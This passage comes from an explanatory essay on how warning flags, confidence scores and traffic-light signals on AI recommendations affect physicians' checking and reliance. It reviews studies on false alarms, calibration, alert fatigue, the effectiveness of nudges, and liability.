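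False alarms should reduce compliance because they make a flagged answer less likely to be wrong. Misses should reduce reliance, in Meyer's sense, because they make an unflagged answer less likely to be right. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016) reviewed earlier experiments in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* and found roughly this pattern. After many false alarms, people spend time verifying an alarm before they respond to it, and after many misses, they go back to watching the process themselves.

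Compliance (acting on a warning) and reliance, in Meyer's sense (taking no action when the system is silent), aren't completely separate. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) asked whether false alarms are worse than misses. In results they published in 2007, false alarms lowered both compliance and reliance, while misses affected only reliance. People who are tired of false alarms may stop trusting the system altogether, even when it gives no warning.

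Missed warnings reduce people's trust in the absence of a warning only if people find out about them. An operator usually learns of a missed alarm when the machine breaks down, but a physician often gets no such feedback.

### The same flag at different error rates

Suppose a cue flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of correct ones. A flag is four times as likely on a wrong answer as on a correct one, so it multiplies the odds that the answer is wrong by four. If there is no flag, those odds are divided by four.

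If half the answers are wrong, as in the physician trials, the odds of an error start at 1 to 1. They become 4 to 1 with a flag and 1 to 4 without one. If 5% are wrong, the odds start at 1 to 19 and become 4 to 19 with a flag and 1 to 76 without one. The table shows what this means for 1,000 answers.

| Error rate | Flagged answers | Flagged and wrong | Unflagged answers | Unflagged and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
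| 50% | 500 | 400 (80%) | 500 | 100 (20%) |
| 20% | 320 | 160 (50%) | 680 | 40 (5.9%) |
| 5% | 230 | 40 (17%) | 770 | 10 (1.3%) |

In the earlier example, where a 5-minute check catches 60% of errors and an uncaught error wastes 100 minutes, a check is worthwhile if the chance of an error is above 8.3%. When half of the answers are wrong, the chance of an error is well above that threshold for both flagged and unflagged answers. The physician should check everything and use the flags only to decide where to start.

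At an error rate of 5%, she would have no reason to check any answers without the cue. With it, she should check the 230 flagged answers and can skip the rest, unless an uncaught error would lose her more than about 640 minutes. Checking the flagged answers takes 1,150 minutes and catches 24 errors, which saves 2,400 minutes. The flags are therefore useful even though five out of six are false alarms.

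They may not seem useful to her, because only about one check in ten finds an error. In the setting with half the answers wrong, nearly half of her checks on flagged answers would find one. Drnec and colleagues cite research in which people spent too much time monitoring a system when fewer than 75% of its alarms were right. The share of flags that are right is just above that level in the first row of the table and far below it in the last.

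Discarding every flagged recommendation can work in a trial but do harm elsewhere. A physician who does this discards 400 wrong recommendations and 100 correct ones in the first row of the table, but 40 wrong ones and 190 correct ones in the last. The cue may also catch fewer than 80% of errors outside a trial, because models share many of their natural mistakes.

### Experiments with imperfect warnings

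One driving experiment happened to use the proportions in the table's first row. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, showed 48 drivers short dashcam clips, half of which contained a hazard that required an immediate response. One group heard a beep in 80% of the clips with a hazard, just as the hazard began, and in 20% of the clips without one. These drivers detected hazards no faster and no more accurately than they did without beeps. The beeps also didn't help a second group, which heard them equally often in clips with and without a hazard.

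In the researchers' first experiment, every clip contained a hazard, so the beeps could miss a hazard but never raise a false alarm. The 46 participants located hazards faster with a beep, even when it came a tenth of a second late. This benefit disappeared in the second experiment, possibly because of false alarms, but that experiment also changed the task by adding clips without hazards, and drivers were already right about 93% of the time. Song and Wolfe cite other studies in which warnings sped up braking even though more than 20% were false alarms. Physicians also have minutes to interpret a warning, whereas these drivers had a second or two.

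In earlier work, Wolfe and others found that visual cues pointing to a place on the road helped drivers find hazards faster, even when only half of the cues were right. But accuracy fell drastically when a cue pointed to the wrong place. Highlighting the wrong sentence in a recommendation might similarly draw a physician's attention away from the error, whereas a single light for the whole answer wouldn't.

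People don't simply ignore a poor cue. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019), 80 students sorted pictures of products, half of them faulty. A bar below each picture advised them to remove the product (red) or let it pass (green). One version of the aid was right 90% of the time for each color, and the other 70%. On their own, the students were better than the poorer aid at telling faulty products from good ones, but worse than the better aid. Their d′, a measure of this ability, was about 1.8, compared with 1.05 for the poorer aid and 2.6 for the better one.

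With the poorer aid, the students' d′ fell to 1.6, so they would have done better to ignore it. Telling them after each decision whether they had been right didn't help. With the better aid, d′ was 2.5 with this feedback and 2.0 without it, and the latter was not significantly better than working alone. Even with feedback, they would have done slightly better by obeying every cue. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that people treat an aid as a teammate, so they give some weight to a bad aid's advice and insist on contributing something themselves even when the aid is good.

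Expertise may reduce the benefit of a cue. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) compared 30 airport screeners with 31 students who looked for guns and knives in X-ray images. Half of each group could use an aid that displayed "Target" or "No target". The aid raised false alarms and sometimes marked the wrong object, but it always displayed "Target" when a weapon was present. It improved the students' performance but not the screeners', although the screeners' answers agreed with both messages more often than the students' did. That agreement doesn't prove that the aid influenced the screeners, because a skilled screener will often reach the same answer as the aid when it is right.

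### Confidence scores that are too high or too low

A badly calibrated confidence score can cause misses if it is too high and false alarms if it is too low.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested AI confidence scores that were on average ten percentage points too low or too high. In their first experiment, 126 people guessed whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, then saw an AI system's answer and confidence score and could change their own answer. The system was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

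After ten photographs, participants said whether the system was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Of those with the underconfident version, 29% chose correctly, as did 26% of those with the overconfident one, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Most people assumed the confidence scores were about right.

In a second experiment, the researchers told another 126 people which kind of system they had. They also showed them the right answer after each of the ten practice photographs, and the system's overall accuracy at the end. About three-quarters of these participants then identified the miscalibration correctly. The table shows how participants in both experiments did on 30 more photographs, without feedback. The rates can be compared within each column, but not between the two kinds of mistake.

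| Average confidence | Told about it? | Over-reliance rate | Under-reliance rate | Accuracy gained from advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | No | 30% | 83% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (right) | No | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | No | 41% | 73% | 7.2 points |
| 60% (too low) | Yes | 32% | 80% | 7.0 points |
| 70% (right) | Yes | 29% | 73% | 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | Yes | 32% | 80% | 8.0 points |

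When people were not told that the system's confidence was miscalibrated, overconfidence increased over-reliance and underconfidence increased under-reliance. Both reduced the benefit of the advice by about 40%. Telling people that the system was overconfident reduced over-reliance from 41% to 32%, but under-reliance rose from 73% to 80%, and accuracy did not improve significantly.

Participants who were told that the system was underconfident trusted its predictions less than people who hadn't been told, even though they had learned that it was more accurate than its confidence scores suggested. Their under-reliance hardly changed. They seem to have concluded that a system with unreliable confidence scores must also give unreliable answers. The researchers ran the two experiments separately and gave the explanation and the feedback together, so the comparison can't show which of them reduced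 trust.

People can learn to correct for an AI system's miscalibrated confidence scores if they get enough feedback. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people each made 50 judgments about whether an AI system had correctly identified the more common color in a cloud of moving dots. The two colors were equally common, so only the system's confidence could help participants judge its answer. After each judgment, they learned whether they had been right. With an overconfident system, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten judgments to 87% in the last ten. With an underconfident one, it rose from 62% to 88%, about the same as with a well-calibrated system.

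Li and Steyvers describe how people interpret a confidence score with a formula:

log(v ÷ (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c ÷ (1 − c))

Here c is the confidence score on the screen, v is the person's estimate of the chance that the system is right, b is their general trust in the system, and w is how strongly they respond to the score. Someone who takes every score at face value has a b of 0 and a w of 1. Participants started with an average b of about 0.60 and an average w of about 0.69. A person with those values treats a score of 50% as about 65% and a score of 20% as about 41%, so a very low score would worry them less than it should. After each judgment, participants adjusted b and w according to how far their expectation had been from the result.

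In another group, high confidence meant that the system was probably wrong, and 44% of participants failed to learn this pattern, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups. Even the participants who learned had conditions that a hospital can't offer. They saw the correct answer within seconds, and the confidence scores separated right and wrong answers so clearly that a perfect user would have been right 97% of the time. A physician who gets delayed feedback on a few cases is more like the participants in Li and colleagues' first experiment, who mostly noticed nothing.

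### Warnings in several levels

Using one flag for very different risks contributes to the false-alarm problem. Wiczorek and Meyer recommend likelihood alarms, which show several levels of certainty. Users can then act on the strongest alarms and examine the weaker ones themselves.

Dividing the 230 flags at an error rate of 5% into strong and weak ones illustrates how this could help. The figures are invented.

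| Signal | Answers | Wrong answers | Chance of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong flag | 68 | 30 | 44% |
| Weak flag | 162 | 10 | 6.2% |
| No flag | 770 | 10 | 1.3% |

At the 8.3% threshold, only the strong flags are worth checking. A user who checks all 230 flagged answers saves 1,250 minutes, while one who checks only the 68 with strong flags saves 1,460. The second user also finds an error in about one check in four instead of one in ten, so she has less reason to stop trusting the flags, but she misses six errors that the extra checks would have caught. If errors do more harm than in this example, the weak flags become worth checking too.

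The Lahore team's three colors are a graded alarm, but a physician who doesn't know how often each color is wrong can't tell whether an orange signal justifies a check. Even accurate levels may not be enough, since truthful confidence labels didn't improve students' overall decisions in Tatasciore and colleagues' study.

### When unlabeled means "probably true"

Research on fake news provides the best evidence on how people treat items without a warning. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found that putting warnings on some false headlines made people more willing to believe those without warnings. Under their explanation, this response can be rational. A headline may have no warning because nobody has checked it or because fact-checkers have cleared it. A reader who thinks it may have been cleared should trust it somewhat more than if there were no warnings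 anywhere.

In the first of two experiments, 5,271 people rated the accuracy of 24 headlines. For some participants, the researchers marked half of the false headlines as disputed. The warning lowered the average accuracy rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the average for false headlines without a warning rose to 0.229. That increase is small, but it is about a quarter of the warning's effect.

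In the second experiment, researchers put a bold "FALSE" stamp on three-quarters of the false headlines and asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. The researchers told them that headlines without a stamp were either true or unchecked. Without any stamps, people would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. With the stamps, they would consider sharing 16.1% of the stamped headlines but 36.2% of the unstamped false ones.

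The warnings still reduced the sharing of false headlines overall, from 29.8% to about 21% averaged across stamped and unstamped headlines. If the sharing rates for stamped and unstamped headlines stayed the same, warnings would increase total sharing of false headlines only if they covered fewer than about 32% of them. But the implied truth effect should shrink as warnings become rarer, because readers have less reason to think that someone has checked the unstamped headlines.

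A third group also saw "TRUE" stamps on three-quarters of the true headlines. MIT News' *The catch to putting warning labels on fake news* reports that sharing of unstamped false headlines then fell to 26.9%, slightly lower than with no stamps at all. A missing stamp now clearly meant that nobody had checked the headline.

Labeling AI-generated images can have a similar side effect. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), the labels made people more likely to believe misleading claims shown with unlabeled, human-made images. According to the paper, Altay and Gilardi found no such effect with labels on headlines, so the effect may depend on the type of content labeled.

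There is less evidence on AI answers. A participant in a study of *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025), a tool that highlights fallacious text, worried that people would assume any text it didn't highlight was fine. The same assumption may explain why shading words made people agree with the model more in Villavicencio and colleagues' study.

Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing faulty flags directly in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*. Twelve people answered quiz questions about fictional company documents using a model's summaries, some of which contained planted errors, and could open the documents to check. Participants got 78% of the questions right without highlights and 88% when one color marked claims that contradicted the documents and another marked claims without support. The highlighting software was unusually accurate, flagging all 104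 faulty sentences and only 19 of the 501 sound ones.

The researchers then reversed the labels on half of a new set of 20 summaries. Participants answered 79% of the questions correctly on the reversed half and 90% on the other half. The 79% is close to the result without highlights, so the wrong labels may have removed the benefit without doing further harm. But the two halves contained different questions, everyone saw this set last, and the test didn't separate the effect of missing flags from that of false ones. There was also no clear sign that participants opened the documents more often when the labels were wrong, even though they had been told the highlights were imperfect.

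### Should safe answers get a green light?

The "TRUE" stamps are the main argument for a green light, but they solved a problem that case-specific warnings may not have. Many headlines had no stamp because nobody had checked them. If software rates every answer, an answer without a red flag has passed the same test as one with a green light. Users can then infer that an unflagged answer is safer, so a green light would add no information.

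The headline experiment suggests that people do make this inference. People were willing to share 40.9% of true headlines when no headlines were stamped, 44.5% of unstamped true headlines when some others were stamped "FALSE", and 46.0% of true headlines stamped "TRUE". The two increases did not differ significantly. A designer who shows only warnings can't assume that users will stay cautious about items without one.

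A green light adds information when the software can't rate every answer. If the display has only red flags, a blank space could mean that the answer passed or that the rating failed. Showing green for a pass and gray for "not rated" lets the user tell these apart. Song and Wolfe point out that "safe" signals are impractical in cars because hazards develop continuously and there is no obvious moment to give one. With an AI recommendation, the obvious moment is when it appears on the screen. A green light may also reduce under-reliance.

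People may treat green as proof that an answer is right. If the cue in the first table showed green for every unflagged answer, 1.3% of green answers would be wrong when 5% of all answers were wrong, and 20% would be wrong when half of all answers were wrong, but the color would look the same. The Lahore team's strict rule for green should reduce this risk, except for mistakes that all three raters share. Showing a measured error rate beside the light would correct the impression that green answers are certain to be right.

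Researchers could test whether green lights themselves make physicians careless. Two groups would see the same recommendations and red flags, but only one group would see green lights on the unflagged recommendations, some of which would be wrong. Both groups would know that the software had rated every recommendation, so they would have the same information. If the group with green lights caught fewer of the unflagged errors, the lights themselves would be doing harm, and the designer could remove them. If both groups caught equally few, removing the lights would not help, and only a cue that missed fewer errors would.

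## Would the effect last in everyday work?

The main experiments on these cues lasted a single session, and participants, including the physicians in the Lahore trial, knew they were in a study. People who sense they are being tested have a reason to look for tricks, and a red light is still a novelty after an hour. A physician who consults a model every day would see thousands of lights, most of them beside sound advice, while patients wait. Blanchard and colleagues say field studies of how people handle AI models' wrong answers are rare. There appears to be no long-run trial of an accuracy figure, or of flags on a language model's own answers, so the evidence has to come from similar tools and older kinds of warning.

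### Traffic lights in Nairobi clinics

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, has used traffic lights with real patients. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 visits, comparing clinicians who had a GPT-4o-based tool called AI Consult with clinicians who did not. The tool reviewed the clinician's notes and orders during the visit. Green meant no concern, yellow meant advice she could open, and red meant a safety problem she had to read about and acknowledge before continuing. The lights rated the clinician's decisions rather than a model's, as the Lahore team's lights did.

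Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. That is about one diagnostic error avoided in every 18 visits. Because the reviewers saw only written records, some of the improvement may reflect fuller notes rather than better care. Patients' reports didn't differ significantly: 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients. Penda and OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, ran the study themselves.

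The benefit grew after an introductory period, once Penda began actively encouraging clinicians to use the tool. A novelty effect would have shrunk, but it is unknown how much of the growth came from the encouragement. Over the study, the share of visits that initially produced a red light fell from 45% to 35%, which Korom and colleagues interpret as clinicians learning to avoid mistakes. Physicians can't make red lights rarer in this way when the lights rate ChatGPT's recommendations, because physicians don't write those recommendations.

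Penda also had to work hard to keep the lights tolerable. Clinicians had to click a button to open an earlier version, and they used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored its correct advice. In tests of the automatic version, red alerts about missing details in the patient's history appeared so often that Penda relaxed the rule that triggered them. At one stage, when a clinician acknowledged a red alert, the software reviewed their half-finished notes, which could set off another.

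### A week with gig drivers

In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) studied how 51 gig drivers responded to displays of uncertainty in a tool that recommended when to work and estimated their earnings. The drivers used the tool for seven days within a two-week period. One version showed a single average for the week, and another showed an average for each day. A third added a pessimistic and an optimistic figure to the weekly average. The last version showed the same range but gave it as what "a driver following this schedule" would earn instead of what "you" would earn.

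Before they started, drivers who saw the range trusted the tool more than drivers who saw only the weekly average (4.2 versus 3.3 on a five-point scale, p = 0.028). By the end of the week, both groups trusted it almost equally. This is one sign that a first reaction to a display may not last, though the final questionnaire used different questions and only 33 drivers completed all seven days.

Drivers who saw daily averages or the hedged wording were about 27 percentage points more likely than those who saw the weekly average to keep using the tool as much as before, even though their trust was no higher. Part of this difference comes from who stayed in the study, because the researchers counted drivers who skipped the next day's survey as no longer relying on the tool.

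Unlike most physicians, the drivers got feedback every day, and they relied on the tool more when they thought its estimates had been accurate. The study measured trust and continued use, so it can't show whether displaying uncertainty keeps people checking.

### What happened to clinical alerts

Hospitals have used another kind of warning for decades. Drug-ordering software interrupts physicians when two drugs might interact or a patient has an allergy, and other reminders tell them when a vaccine or screening test is due. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites a review in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. These rates show that on-screen warnings can become routine, but they don't measure how often clinicians ignored something important, because overriding an alert is often the right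 decision.

Ancker and colleagues analyzed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted about a fifth of them. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of alerts about drug interactions and allergies.

The researchers tested two explanations for alert fatigue. If clinicians are overloaded, they should accept fewer alerts when they receive more of them, especially uninformative ones. If they get used to an alert, they should respond to it often at first and then less and less.

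The data fit overload better. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. These figures compare different clinicians, and those who received more reminders may have differed in other ways, such as having sicker patients. The researchers found no decline over time in responses to six newly introduced reminders. But they cite an earlier study of alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial, in which the response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

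Designers would respond to the two explanations differently. If physicians grow used to red lights, a new color or position might restore the effect for a while. If they are overloaded, the software should remove some lights, starting with those that add no new information. For example, if a physician has already checked a flagged recommendation and found it sound, the software could record that and not flag the same advice at the patient's next visit.

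Some prompts have had an effect over a full year. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* (Wang and Groene, 2020) describes studies in which the record system asked physicians to accept or cancel an order for a test or vaccine that the patient was due for. Over the year, orders rose by about 12 percentage points for colonoscopies and mammograms and by 6.6 points for flu vaccines, relative to practices without the prompt. In a year-long trial with 28 clinicians, an alert that asked for a written justification for each antibiotic prescription had no detectable effect. Yearly averages can't show whether responses were fading by the end of the year.

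The successful prompts appeared when the physician could act on them with one click. Responding to a flag on a diagnosis takes several minutes of thought, and the flag doesn't provide the right answer. Its long-run effect could easily be weaker, even if physicians notice it just as often.

### How well do nudges work on health professionals?

Most research on nudging health professionals concerns reminders and similar prompts. *Nudge strategies to improve healthcare providers' implementation of evidence-based guidelines* (Yoong, Hall and colleagues, 2020) collected 42 randomized trials from seven reviews by Cochrane, an organization that summarizes medical evidence. Of 57 outcomes, 86% moved in the intended direction, and about half of those changes were statistically significant. For yes-or-no outcomes, the median odds ratio was 1.62, which would raise the rate of a behavior from 50% to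 about 62%. Many of the trials followed clinicians for six months or more.

These results are encouraging but only loosely relevant. About half of the trials combined the nudge with something else, such as training. The nudges also mostly reminded clinicians to do things they already knew they should do, like washing their hands or ordering a mammogram, whereas a physician who looks at a flagged diagnosis has to work out whether it is wrong.

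*Nudging healthcare professionals in clinical settings* (Sant'Anna, Vilhelmsson and Wolf, 2021) reviewed 30 studies, most of which reported significant improvements. Two of them used a closer parallel to an accuracy figure, displaying relevant facts, such as the price of a test, without asking for a response. The review calls this information transparency. Neither study reported a significant improvement.

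### The dispute over nudges in general

Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, pooled 447 effects and found an average of 0.43 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. But journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, which inflates such averages. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, corrected the same data for this bias and got an average of 0.04. For nudges that provide information, the category closest to accuracy cues and case-specific warnings, the average fell from 0.25 to zero. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08. They add that researchers have barely identified the conditions under which nudges work.

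Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) disputes that the average effect is near zero. The corrections that produce this estimate assume that the true effects of different nudges form a symmetrical bell curve. Under that assumption, 91% of published effects being positive implies that many negative results went unpublished. But the same data could arise if most nudges do very little, a few do a lot, and hardly any backfire. Replication Index estimates that about 72% of the significant positive results would be significant again if the studies were repeated exactly. The pooled studies also test very different interventions. The largest effect came from a cafeteria where customers ate more when served bigger portions.

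The objection is sound but doesn't help a designer much. If a few nudges work well and most barely work, the success of another nudge is no reason to expect a traffic light to succeed. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, suggests that people's responses to a nudge depend on whether they already wanted the option it promotes. Physicians presumably want to catch wrong diagnoses, but they may not want to spend five minutes on each flag.

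In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) obtained every trial, published or not, run by two of the largest US nudge units, which test nudges for government agencies. Those nudges raised the share of people who took the desired action by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. They attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges.

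The table applies the same shrinkage to the Lahore trial's 7.6-point gain. The middle row removes only the part of the gap that selective publication explains. As in the earlier calculation, the third column assumes that the whole gain came from better top-choice diagnoses on six vignettes.

| Assumption | Gain in score | Extra correct diagnoses per 100 physicians | Physicians needed for an 80% chance of detecting it |
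|---|---|---|---|
| No shrinkage | 7.6 points | 76 | 100 |
| Selective publication only | 3.1 points | 31 | 580 |
| Full gap between journals and nudge units | 1.2 points | 12 | 3,800 |

This illustration is not a forecast. The government trials measured whether people took up a program or service, not how well they reasoned. The Lahore team registered its trial in advance, which makes a disappointing result harder to hide. Its traffic light also gave physicians new information as well as a prompt. The gain would also change in everyday use because far fewer than half of a good model's recommendations are wrong.

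### When the model changes

As models improve, users meet fewer errors, and the remaining ones are likely to be harder to spot. A model that once made up test results may now draw a plausible but wrong conclusion from real ones. Both changes make checking less useful. In the earlier example, a five-minute check prevented an average loss of six minutes when the model was 90% accurate. If the chance of an error falls from 10% to 2% and a check catches 30% of errors instead of 60%, the same check prevents an average loss of only 0.6 minutes. A physician who then stops checking may be acting reasonably, but she will be out of practice when a serious error occurs.

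An accuracy figure applies to one version of a model. OpenAI has already replaced GPT-5.1, the model used in the Lahore trial, several times, and a hospital that switched models but kept the old figure on the screen would be describing software it no longer used. The new model isn't always more accurate, so the old figure could be too high. Penda, for example, chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, because late advice is useless, and built its tool so that a cheaper model could replace it.

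Even an up-to-date accuracy figure can mislead if it doesn't show whether the model guesses or responds "I don't know" when it lacks the answer. That difference affects how much checking its answers need.

Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 30, the first gives 18 wrong answers and declines to answer 12 times, while the second gives one wrong answer and declines 29 times. Both are "70% accurate", but about 80% of the answers the first model gives are right, compared with 99% for the second. The error rate among the answers a model gives is the more useful figure, because a hospital could switch from one model to the other and see the same overall accuracy even though the need for checking had changed greatly.

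A hospital could display the model's version and test date beside the accuracy figure, and remove the figure whenever the model changes until someone retests it. Retesting takes a lot of work when errors are rare. To estimate a 2% error rate to within one percentage point, reviewers would have to grade about 750 answers, and the supplier might release another version before they finished. The case-specific warning also needs rechecking when the raters change, because a correction that makes one group's confidence accurate may not work for the next group.

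### Time to check

A flag can also fail because it comes at a bad time. Penda first planned to review a visit when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then, the clinician had often explained the next steps to the patient and found it awkward to take them back, so Penda moved the review to when the clinician finished each part of the record. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 study, said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they had opened a patient's chart for another reason. They also said time pressure contributed to alert fatigue.

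Ancker and colleagues found no link between how many patients or visits a clinician had in a year and how often she accepted alerts. That seems to conflict with the interviews, but a yearly total is a poor measure of how rushed she was when a particular alert appeared. The most relevant evidence in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, another 2026 review, is a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than ten. The review also lists possible remedies, such as ranking alerts by severity and hiding those that a prescriber always rejects. Hospitals have so far tried these mostly at single sites. Hiding rejected alerts is risky for AI advice, because the software could learn to hide exactly the warnings that an overly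 trusting physician ignores.

Blanchard and colleagues conclude that features that make checking easier, such as links to sources, reduce reliance on wrong answers more dependably than general warnings do. But sources help only people who read them critically. In the study of 46 physicians described earlier, a citation that seemed to support the model's wrong answer made physicians much more likely to accept it. For a diagnosis, the quickest useful check may be to follow a link from each claim to the line in the patient's record that supports it, since a made-up test result would have no such line.

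### Who is responsible for a flagged answer?

If a physician accepts a recommendation marked with a red light and harms a patient, there will be a record that she was warned. It is unclear how a court would treat that record, and the cases that Blanchard and colleagues discuss involve neither physicians nor such warnings. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was available elsewhere on its website. The airline had argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. Courts in several countries have also penalized lawyers for filing documents with citations made up by an AI model, which the courts treated as a failure to verify.

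These decisions suggest that a warning won't by itself protect the organization that provides the model, and that a professional remains responsible for checking what she uses. A case-specific warning could make her position worse than a general one does, because it shows that the software flagged this particular answer as doubtful. Holding that against her would be harsh if most flags are false alarms. A physician who fears being blamed may reject every flagged recommendation, including the correct ones, because nobody is likely to blame her for rejecting advice marked with a red light. If an unflagged answer turns out to be wrong, it is unclear whether she can defend herself by pointing to the green light.

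The supplier may set the threshold to flag too many answers, because a missed error may bring a lawsuit, while a false alarm takes several minutes of the physician's time and does the supplier no harm. Excessive flagging is how clinical alerts became routine. The supplier may also be tempted to overstate the accuracy figure, because a high one helps sell the product. Blanchard and colleagues note that US regulators have acted against exaggerated claims about AI, including a $193,000 penalty for DoNotPay, which marketed its chatbot as equivalent to a human lawyer without evidence. A hospital can limit both problems in its contract by requiring the supplier to report how many flagged and unflagged answers turned out to be wrong, and by having its own staff measure the accuracy figure.
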